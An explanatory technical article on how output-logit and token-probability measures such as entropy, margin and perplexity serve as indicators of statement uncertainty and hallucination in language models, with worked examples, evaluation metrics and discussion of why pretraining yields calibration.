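# Output-logit distributions as indicators of statement uncertainty in language models

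## What are output logits, and what does uncertainty about a statement mean?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, the model computes a score, called an output logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function turns these logits into probabilities, a selection rule picks one token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

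Readers normally see only the token the model selected. The scores of the other tokens are also informative, because a model's probabilities tend to be more spread out when it answers a factual question wrongly than when it answers correctly. Detectors use this tendency to estimate statement uncertainty, which is how likely a whole claim or answer is to be wrong, given the available signals. They need little extra computation, since the model already produces the scores, but they are imperfect, partly because of what those scores measure. Most of the experiments use open models of 360 million to 70 billion parameters answering short questions, so the findings may not hold for larger systems or longer texts.

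### From logits to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word. According to its chapter on Transformers, the dominant type of network, the last layer produces a vector of numbers for the latest token, called its hidden state. A linear layer multiplies this vector by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, which yields one logit per entry. The largest Llama 3.1 model, an open model from Meta, has a hidden state of 16,384 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it produces about 128,000 logits at each step.

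A logit can be any real number and means little alone. Take the text "The capital of Australia is" and suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary holds only three tokens: Canberra with a logit of 5, Sydney with 4 and Melbourne with 2. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The three exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4, with a total of 210.4, so the probabilities come to about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (rounding pushes the sum slightly above one).

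The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Canberra's logit is one higher than Sydney's, so Canberra is *e* (about 2.7) times as probable, whatever else is in the vocabulary. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change any of the probabilities.

Temperature is a number T that divides all the logits before softmax. A temperature above one shrinks the gaps between logits and flattens the distribution, while a temperature below one widens the gaps and sharpens the distribution.

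| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Sydney | 4 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Temperature changes the candidates' probabilities but not their order, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.55 can come from the same model on the same prompt. Comparing probabilities across studies therefore requires knowing the temperature used in each.

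### Writing text and scoring it afterwards

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. On the Australian prompt it produces Canberra every time, and the output doesn't show that Sydney had a probability of 0.26. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. On the same prompt, about 29 runs in 100 would name the wrong city at temperature 1, and about 45 at temperature 2.

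Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding produces generic, repetitive text, while unrestricted sampling picks too many odd tokens, which are individually improbable but together make up a sizeable share of the distribution. Practical systems therefore lower the temperature or exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the system keeps only the top two cities, Canberra's probability rises from 0.71 to 0.73, although the model has not changed.

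A third procedure, teacher forcing, comes from training. The model receives the true text up to each position, regardless of what it would have written, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the next token is Canberra and 1.35 if it is Sydney. The same procedure can be used without training, by running an existing answer through a model and recording the probability of each token.

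One model can score an answer that another model wrote. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a method for target models whose logits are unavailable, in which a proxy model reproduces the target's response and supplies its own logits. The risk is that these logits reflect the proxy's uncertainty, which may be high where the target's was low.

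### A token is not a claim

The probability of 0.71 for Canberra concerns the next token. Whether the finished sentence is true is a different matter, as two sentences show:

- "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra."
- "The capital of Australia is Sydney, New South Wales."

To write the true sentence, the model has to choose "the" where it could have chosen "Canberra". Suppose we add "the" to the vocabulary with a logit of 5. The probability of "Canberra" drops from 0.71 to 0.41, and "the" also gets 0.41. But if "the" nearly always leads to "the city of Canberra", the two tokens together give a probability of 0.83 to the same claim, and the apparent uncertainty is mostly about phrasing. In the false sentence, by contrast, "Wales" is close to certain after "Sydney, New South", so a detector that looked only at this last token would not flag the false statement.

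The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that token probability mixes linguistic variation with uncertainty about meaning, because many wordings express one meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quiz question about whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are the same answer and deserve similarly high confidence, but they are different strings with different token probabilities. Short answers reduce this problem, which is one reason experimenters like them.

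Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the correctness of one sampled response from the model's chance of answering the question correctly. If the model samples Canberra 71% of the time, its chance on the question is 0.71, but a particular response that reads "Sydney" is wrong. A forecast of 0.71 matches the model's chance exactly, yet when scored against single responses it still has an expected squared error of 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that this variance is exactly the difference between scoring a forecast against single responses and scoring it against the model's chance. Statement uncertainty concerns a single response, while the output distribution at the answer token describes something closer to the model's chance on the question, so a detector has to estimate the first from the second.

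### Missing knowledge and several good answers

If the prompt is changed to "One large city in Australia is" and the logits stay at 5, 4 and 2, the probabilities are again 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, but all three answers are now correct. The spread therefore no longer indicates a risk of a wrong answer, as it did in the question about the capital.

Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from variety or randomness in the right answers aleatoric. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both for language models. Questions about niche technical topics or events after training produce epistemic uncertainty, which more data, document retrieval or further training can reduce. Storytelling and open-ended dialogue produce aleatoric uncertainty, which training cannot remove because many continuations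 are equally valid.

According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the output distribution alone cannot tell the two apart, whether it is summarized by sequence likelihood or by entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread). The Australian example shows why, since different situations there produce identical numbers.

One proposed way around this uses the logits before softmax. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* treats them as evidence for each candidate. It uses the peakedness of the distribution to represent aleatoric uncertainty and the total amount of evidence to represent epistemic uncertainty, through the formula K / Σ(α(k) + 1), where K is the number of candidates and α(k) is the evidence for candidate k. If the logits themselves served as evidence, 5, 4 and 2 would give 3/14,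 or 0.21, while 15, 14 and 12 would give 3/44, or 0.07, even though softmax turns both sets into the same probabilities. The idea is attractive, but the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly reward a model for making the overall level of its logits meaningful. Experiments are needed to determine whether that level is informative.

Ou and colleagues find the split between data uncertainty and model uncertainty too crude for generated text. They identify four sources of uncertainty: the input (a reworded prompt shifts the answer), the model's parameters (another training run would have produced other weights), the token distribution, and the decoding step that draws from it. In their account, data and model uncertainty combine in the token distribution and carry over to later tokens, which makes them hard to separate during ordinary use.

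*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that there is no widely accepted framework for uncertainty in generative models, and that in practice most researchers simply look for a score that tracks whether the answer is correct, often without saying that they want to measure epistemic uncertainty. This is workable for questions with a single right answer, because they remove most of the spread in probability that comes from having several acceptable answers. However, a detector tuned on such questions has not been tuned to handle questions with more than one right answer.

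### Three levels of access

What a detector can use depends on what the model's operator exposes.

With text-only access, often called black-box access, an outsider sees no logits but can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence. Grey-box access adds output probabilities, and white-box access adds the internal activations, including the hidden states of every layer. Researchers use these terms differently. For example, Ou and colleagues recognise only two levels and count token probabilities as white-box, whereas Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, treat them as a separate middle level.

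Grey-box access varies in how much of the output distribution it provides. The minimum is the actual-token probability, which is the probability of the token that appears in the text. Fuller access provides the whole distribution at each step. Commercial interfaces often return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, if they return any; Bar-Shalom and colleagues mention OpenAI's as an example. They point out that an actual-token probability of 0.5 doesn't show whether the remaining probability belongs to one other token or is spread across many tokens with 0.01 each.

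Information is lost at each stage between a model's last hidden state and its printed text. The logits are the hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix, so they cannot contain any information that the hidden state lacks. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, a top-K list drops all but the K most likely tokens, and the printed text shows only the chosen tokens. Output probabilities are a compromise, since they carry less information than the hidden state but are available to people who cannot see inside the model.

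### How researchers judge a detector

Testing a detector requires a set of answers labeled right or wrong. Unit tests can supply the labels for program code, and comparison with a reference answer usually supplies them for quiz questions. The detector gives each answer an uncertainty score, and the evaluation measures how well the scores agree with the labels.

Suppose a model names four capitals, and the detector's score is simply one minus the probability of the answer (the figures are invented).

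| Answer | Label | Probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: Paris | right | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Turkey: Istanbul | wrong | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Australia: Canberra | right | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Kazakhstan: Almaty | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. The two wrong answers and two right answers here form four pairs. Almaty scores above both right answers, and Istanbul scores above Paris but below Canberra. Three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

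AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so doubling or squaring every score in the table would leave it at 0.75. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the confidence that a model states in words is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers well.

A working system also needs a threshold for flagging answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only Almaty, so precision is 1 and recall is one half. With a threshold of 0.15, it flags everything except Paris, which raises recall to 1 and lowers precision to two thirds. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. In this example it is 0.83, using the usual stepwise calculation.

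*ChainUQ* (2026) recommends the precision-recall area particularly when right and wrong answers are very unequal in number. The area needs careful interpretation because it depends on the proportion of answers in the class being sought. Ou and colleagues report results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on TriviaQA quiz questions and HumanEval programming tasks. A score based on perplexity (roughly, the average improbability of the tokens) had a higher AUROC on TriviaQA than on HumanEval (71.0% against 63.8%) but a lower precision-recall area (35.1% against 68.0%). Another score, hardly better than guessing on either dataset, had precision-recall areas of 16.6% on TriviaQA and 57.5% on HumanEval. Most of the difference in area between the datasets therefore reflects how often the model was right on each. Studies also differ in whether they treat right or wrong answers as the class being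 sought, which changes the area too.

Macro-F1 summarises performance at one threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for the two classes. At the threshold of 0.15, F1 is 0.80 for the wrong answers and 0.67 for the right ones, so macro-F1 is 0.73. Equal weighting penalises a detector that performs poorly on the rarer class. If 90% of answers are right, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate, but its F1 for wrong answers is zero and its macro-F1 is 0.47.

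### Ranking well and being calibrated

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all answers with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. If 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.5 and 20 are right, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. It would also be 0.09 if the 60 answers had a confidence of 0.6, which is 0.15 too low. As *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes, the measure does not show whether a model is over- or underconfident. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (one for right, zero for wrong), depends on both calibration and separation. For the four capitals it is 0.22, mostly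 because of Istanbul.

A detector can be well calibrated without being able to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a clear example, a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its scores which answers to check. It is just as easy to construct a detector that ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. If every right answer gets 0.52 and every wrong one gets 0.51, the AUROC is 1 even though the confidences are far from the actual accuracy.

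Real scores show a milder version of this split between ranking and calibration. In tests of Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues found that perplexity ranked answers better than whole-sequence probability (AUROC of 71.0% against 67.6%) but had a much higher calibration error (73.9% against 52.4%).

Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that miscalibration had grown even as classification errors fell, and that fitting a single temperature was often the most effective fix. In simple cases this does little for ranking, because rescaling all the finished scores uniformly keeps their order. In language models, temperature keeps the order of tokens within one distribution but can reorder answers to different questions. For example, a token with probability 0.5 and one equal rival stays at 0.5 at any temperature,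 but a token with probability 0.5 and fifty rivals at 0.01 each falls to 0.12 at temperature 2. This is consistent with the result of Lamb and colleagues, who fitted a single temperature on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers.

Neither property guarantees that an individual answer is correct. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return typed decisions, reports AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96, but four of the 728 Portuguese answers with a displayed confidence of 1.00 were wrong. That error rate is compatible with good calibration, given rounding.

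For filtering out errors, good ranking is harder to find than good calibration. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that they found in published work on factual questions. Withholding enough uncertain answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct ones. This loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

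## Which numbers describe the shape of the distribution?

A detector needs a single number for each answer to rank them, but a model like Llama 3.1 produces about 128,000 probabilities per token. Researchers therefore summarise each distribution with a few measures and combine the values across all the tokens in an answer. Some measures depend only on the distribution, while others also depend on which token appears in the text.

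We return to the Australian example, with probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and assume the text continues with "Canberra". In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, z₁ and z₂ are their logits, w is the written token, and ln is the natural logarithm, so entropies are in nats.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | p₁ | 0.71 |
| Margin in probability | p₁ − p₂ | 0.45 |
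| Margin in logits | z₁ − z₂ | 1 |
| Entropy | H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i) | 0.71 |
| Varentropy | Σ p(i) (ln p(i))² − H² | 0.44 |
| Surprisal of the written token | −ln p(w) | 0.35 |
| Rank of the written token | number of tokens with p(i) > p(w) | 0 |
| Entropy over the alternatives | −Σ q(i) ln q(i), where q(i) = p(i) / (1 − p(w)) and i ≠ w | 0.37 |

Surprisal is the same quantity as the training loss. Entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by probability. The three cities have surprisals of 0.35, 1.35 and 3.35. Multiplying each by its probability gives 0.246, 0.350 and 0.118, which add up to 0.714. The match with the top probability is a coincidence. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all the candidates are equally likely, which here gives ln 3, or 1.10. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of candidates, in this case about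 two.

Varentropy is the variance of the surprisals. It is zero whenever all the candidates are equally likely, however many there are.

If the text continued with "Sydney", the first five values in the table would stay the same. The surprisal would rise to 1.35 and the rank to 1, while the entropy over the alternatives would fall to 0.19, because Canberra would hold most of the remaining probability. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses the entropy over the alternatives in a hallucination detector to separate how evenly probability is spread among them from the probability of the written token.

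Their detector also tracks how uncertainty changes between tokens. It computes the entropy of a two-way split between the written token and all other tokens, h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and subtracts the value at the previous token. If the previous token, "is", had a probability of 0.99, its h is 0.06. The h for "Canberra" is 0.61, so the change is +0.55, a sudden loss of certainty at the word that states the fact. Shapiro and colleagues describe this as a comparison with the strongest alternative, but their formula pools all the alternatives.

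Shapiro and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and interpret a high average as a sign of concentration. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reverses the sign of the same average, calls it token confidence, and explains that a peaked distribution leaves the other candidates with tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are very negative. A simple example supports this second interpretation. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an average log-probability of −3.08, while three equal probabilities have an average of −1.10, so the flatter distribution has the higher average. A trained classifier can learn either direction, but a person setting a threshold by hand could apply it in the wrong direction.

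### The written token's probability is not enough

Suppose the written token has a probability of 0.5. The remaining 0.5 could all belong to one other token (an even split) or be spread across fifty tokens with 0.01 each (a long tail).

| Measure | Even split | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the written token | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Margin in probability | 0 | 0.49 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 2.65 |
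| Varentropy | 0 | 3.83 |
| Entropy over the alternatives | 0 | 3.91 |

The two cases have the same surprisal but differ on the other measures, and which case looks more uncertain depends on the measure. The even split is more uncertain by margin, which is zero, while the long tail is more uncertain by entropy, which is equivalent to about 14 equally likely candidates. Neither ordering is right in general. An even split between "Canberra" and "Sydney" means a serious risk of error, but one between "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" means almost none, because both name the same place.

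Low probabilities are just as ambiguous. Bar-Shalom and colleagues point out that a probability of 0.1 can belong to the leading token in a diffuse distribution or to an unlikely token in a peaked one. If ten tokens have probability 0.1 each, the entropy is 2.30 and the written token has rank 0. If another token has probability 0.9, the entropy is 0.33 and the written token has rank 1. The written token's surprisal is 2.30 in both cases.

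This second pattern is common when a model scores text from another source. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang et al., 2026) compared training text written by people or stronger models with text the model had sampled itself. Only the outside text contained a cluster of tokens with both low probability and low entropy. In one example, the training text has "truncated icosahedron" where the model assigns a high probability to "ball". The wording is unexpected but not false, so surprisal under teacher forcing partly measures how unusual the wording is.

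### What a top-K list does to entropy

Entropy is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so a top-K list supplies only part of it. OpenAI's interface returned at most 20 tokens per step when Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) published *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. They note that this interface and vLLM, a popular program for running models, typically report log-probabilities at temperature 1, whatever sampling temperature the user sets. This makes figures from different users easier to compare but doesn't recover the missing tokens.

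Researchers deal with the missing probability in different ways. Moslonka and colleagues sum −p log p over the returned tokens and leave out the rest. Shapiro and colleagues first rescale the returned probabilities so that they sum to one. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), a study of errors in machine-read documents, treats all the missing probability as one extra token. Applied to the long tail, whose true entropy is 2.65, these methods give:

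| Treatment of the missing tokens | K = 5 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.53 | 1.22 |
| Rescale the returned tokens | 0.37 | 1.40 |
| Count them as one extra token | 0.89 | 1.58 |

All of these values are far too low. With K = 5, two of the methods give the long tail a lower entropy than the even split, which has an entropy of 0.69 under every method, so they rank the two distributions in the wrong order.

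Moslonka and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the missing entropy by assuming that the missing probability Q is spread evenly over the remaining tokens. In nats, the bound is −Q (ln Q − ln(N − K)), where N is the number of tokens that the sampling settings allow. For the long tail with K = 20 and N = 51, Q is 0.31 and the bound is 1.43. Adding the bound to 1.22 gives the true entropy of 2.65, because the tail is even. If N were a full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the bound would be about 4.0, too loose to be much use.

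Real distributions usually have much thinner tails. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, and found that the median probability outside the top 10 tokens was below 0.0001. Across 12 models, Shapiro and colleagues found that the top token held 57–65% of the probability, the top five 88–98% and the top 20 95–99.7%. Diao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.999 between entropy computed from the top 20 tokens and exact entropy.

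These figures justify a list of 20 for most tokens, and Shapiro and colleagues' trained detector gained little beyond the top 10. However, a median or an overall correlation mostly reflects easy tokens, such as the endings of familiar phrases. Truncation removes the most probability from flat distributions, which are the ones a detector most needs to measure. Truncated entropies computed with different values of K are also hard to compare. Diao and colleagues divide the entropy by ln K, so that 1 means an even spread over the list, but this doesn't restore the missing tail.

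### What softmax discards

A token's log-probability equals its logit minus the log-sum-exp, ln Σ exp(z(j)), which is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. In the Australian example the log-sum-exp is 5.35, so Canberra's log-probability is 5 − 5.35 = −0.35. Adding 10 to every logit raises the log-sum-exp to 15.35 and leaves the log-probability at −0.35. Softmax therefore discards only the common level of the logits, which is one number at each step.

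Some detectors are designed to use the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes. One example is the energy score, −T ln Σ exp(z(j)/T), averaged over the tokens of the answer, where T is a temperature. *D²HScore* (2025) includes it as a baseline. At T = 1, the score would be −5.35 for the original logits and −15.35 after the shift. *Semantic Energy* (2025) computes a more complex score from raw logits.

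In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the level of the logits is meaningful because training raises the logits of suitable tokens, so that the logits accumulate evidence. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a president, the most likely first name had a probability of only 0.377, because many answers were suitable. A model trained on a question three times, with three different answers, could assign the same probabilities as a model trained on it 3,000 times with the same three answers, despite having far less evidence. On this view, several high logits mean that the model has evidence for several good answers, while uniformly low logits mean that it lacks knowledge.

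The difficulty is again that the training loss does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is p(i) − y(i), where p(i) is the model's probability for token i, and y(i) is 1 for the true next token and 0 for all others. Since the p(i) and the y(i) each sum to one, the gradient along an equal shift of all the logits is exactly zero, as Kim (2026) shows in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*. Ma and colleagues anticipate this objection by rewriting the loss as a sum of terms, one of which constrains the size of the logits, and conclude that training does control the level. But the rewritten sum is the same function as the original loss, so the other terms must cancel any effect of an equal shift.

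*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) shows that subtracting the average column from every column of the matrix that turns hidden states into logits leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The subtraction does shift the logits, by an amount that depends on the hidden state and therefore differs from step to step. Two models could write identical text with identical probabilities and still rank the same statements differently by log-sum-exp.

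The level could still carry information that training never directly rewarded, because it is a function of the hidden state, which may differ between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. How informative it is probably varies between models, partly because some developers deliberately control the level. They do so because very large logits cause rounding errors. In an example from Stollenwerk and colleagues, one logit is 128.5 and ten are 128, and rounding the largest down to 128 cuts its probability from 0.142 to 0.091. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, therefore added 0.0001 times the square of the log-sum-exp to the training loss, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). This penalty, known as z-loss, pulls the log-sum-exp towards zero on both familiar and unfamiliar text. Google's Gemma 2 instead squeezes every logit into the range from −30 to 30. Because of these differences, a threshold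 on raw logits that works for one model has no obvious meaning for another.

### From tokens to a statement

Suppose a model answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and each word is one token. The made-up token probabilities are 0.90, 0.90, 0.99, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.26. A second answer, "It is Canberra", has probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.71. The table shows the results of common rules for combining token values into one score. A more negative log-probability or a higher perplexity means more uncertainty.

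| Rule | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | "It is Canberra" | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −1.63 | −1.14 | Sydney |
| Mean log-probability | −0.27 | −0.38 | Canberra |
| Perplexity, exp(−mean) | 1.31 | 1.46 | Canberra |
| Minimum log-probability | −1.35 | −0.69 | Sydney |
| Mean of the lowest two | −0.73 | −0.52 | Sydney |

The sum is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability. That probability is 0.20 for the Sydney answer and 0.32 for the Canberra answer. The mean ranks the Sydney answer higher because the one doubtful word is averaged with five easy ones. Perplexity gives the same ranking as the mean because it is a monotonic transformation of it.

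The sum has the opposite weakness. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-probability sum of −2.11, so it looks less reliable than the Sydney answer even though it contains no doubtful token. The minimum avoids both problems but depends on a single token, which may have nothing to do with the facts. In "It is Canberra", the least likely token is "It", which only affects the phrasing.

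Averaging the lowest few tokens is a compromise. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe Min-K%, which averages the lowest K% of a text's token log-probabilities. Its inventors designed it to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. K here is a percentage of the text's tokens, not the length of a top-K list. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) applies the idea to long chains of reasoning, where the lowest 5–15% of tokens best separated correct from incorrect chains. Some of the low-probability tokens were words that express doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", but many were interchangeable openers such as "Okay" and "Alright".

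Another method, TokenSAR, weights each token by how much the meaning changes when that token is removed (*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, 2025). It needs a second model to judge similarity of meaning. If the city had half the weight in each answer above and the other words shared the rest equally, the scores would be −0.70 for Sydney and −0.37 for Canberra.

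For long outputs, researchers often average confidence over stretches of text before looking for the least confident part. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages token confidence over groups of neighbouring tokens, then scores the reasoning chain by its lowest group, the mean of its lowest 10% of groups, or its final part. Using the lowest group makes the score depend on length again, because a longer chain has more groups and so more chances of a low one. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* examines this possibility.

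Length bias also appears in scores that were meant to remove it. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school mathematics, using 2,000 random examples from each dataset. On one translation dataset, the summarisation set and the mathematics set, longer outputs looked more uncertain by whole-sequence probability but less uncertain by perplexity and mean entropy. Translation quality hardly varied with length, so for translation these trends were mostly bias. To correct for length, the paper fits a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

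Removing the effect of length can be a mistake, though. In the mathematics problems, longer answers were wrong more often, so Vashurin and colleagues add the trend in quality with length back for such tasks. *TokUR* (2025), a study of uncertainty in reasoning, likewise found that dividing the log-likelihood by length lowered its AUROC, and that length alone was a competitive predictor of errors. A summed score may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the question, which a detector could estimate more simply by counting tokens.

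The same rules work with entropy in place of log-probability. *HD-NDEs* (2025), for example, uses the average and maximum of each as baselines. Moslonka and colleagues call the average entropy over an answer its entropy production rate. Their trained version also uses maximum values, because a single spike can indicate a hallucination in an otherwise confident answer. An average hides such spikes. For example, the Sydney answer has the same mean log-probability as an answer of six tokens that all have a probability of 0.76, where no token stands out.

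### LogitScope

*LogitScope* (Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca, 2026) presents an open-source tool of the same name that computes several of these measures. The tool runs a text through any model compatible with the Hugging Face Transformers library and computes the probability, surprisal, entropy and varentropy at each token, along with the skewness of the surprisals and the running perplexity. It needs no labelled data or repeated sampling. A web interface colours each token by the chosen measure and lists the alternatives to a token when the user clicks on it.

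Ahmed and colleagues used SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, a very small model, to score only the 320-token preamble of the United States Declaration of Independence and a copy of it with the words in reverse order. Reversing the words raised the mean entropy from 1.70 to 6.33, the varentropy from 3.46 to 8.63 and the perplexity from 11.75 to about 1,834, and lowered the mean token probability from 0.55 to 0.09.

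The experiment confirms that the measures respond strongly when a text stops being grammatical. It provides no evidence about factual errors, because neither version contains statements labelled true or false and the model wrote neither of them. Ahmed and colleagues still suggest using the tool to detect hallucinations, because they say regions of high entropy and varentropy often coincide with invented content. They acknowledge that models can be confidently wrong and that high entropy may reflect real ambiguity. They leave large-scale comparisons with human judgments of quality to future work.

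By their formula, two equally likely options have a varentropy of zero, as in the even split above, while one likely token with a long tail of unlikely ones has a varentropy of 3.83. This also casts doubt on their reading of high entropy with high varentropy as a sign that several distinct options are competing. To find a close contest between two answers, a user would do better to check the margin.

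## Why would token probabilities track whether a statement is true?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false, so any link between the model's probabilities and the truth has to come from the text itself. The usual argument is that training makes the probabilities match how texts continue, and texts mostly agree on well-known facts, so a peaked distribution is a sign of a well-known fact. This argument has gaps, and training after pretraining widens some of them.

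### How the training loss produces calibration

Suppose that 95% of the training texts containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 5% with "Sydney". The average training loss, which is the average surprisal of the word that follows, depends on how the model divides its probability:

| p(Canberra) | p(Sydney) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
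| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.35 |

The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the shares in the texts, whatever those shares are. Too little certainty raises the loss on the common continuation, and too much raises it on the rare one. In the last row, for example, each "Sydney" text has a loss of 6.9 nats. The distribution should therefore be peaked where texts agree and spread out where they differ. Agreement is some evidence of truth, because people who know the capital all write "Canberra", while those who are mistaken may write "Sydney" or "Melbourne".

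Most questions never appear word for word in the training text, so the model's confidence also has to be reliable on new questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining should produce a calibrated model because it should correct any miscalibration that is easy to fix. For example, if a model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on many questions but gets only 60% of them right, lowering that probability to 60% on those questions would reduce the average loss by about 0.02 nats.

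Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this explanation: a model is perfectly calibrated on a dataset exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind lowers its loss there. These adjustments multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, then rescale the total to one. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds these reductions in loss, and they support this assumption with proofs of weaker claims.

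The adjustment is also hard to make one token at a time. To lower the chance of an answer that means "Paris", the model has to change the probabilities of the first token, before the wording of the answer is determined. Calibration should therefore appear only where the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, which is plausible for naming a capital city but not for a long calculation. To test this, the researchers trained small add-on networks for Qwen2.5 base models (models with pretraining only) to predict that distribution directly for school mathematics problems. Calibration was better for combinations of model and answer style where this prediction was easier.

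Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take all the texts that a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare the model's total probability for this set with the set's share of real text. The gap, δ, equals the size of the slope of the loss as one scales the probabilities of the whole set up or down. The slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so δ is zero there too. This is a weak form of calibration that requires no knowledge, since a model that gives every possible text the same probability also has a δ of zero.

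### Popular falsehoods

This reasoning doesn't involve truth. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, makes the point explicit for the framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024. In that framework, a fact is any statement that the source texts can contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. It can therefore hallucinate by making a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, but not by repeating one of Wikipedia's errors.

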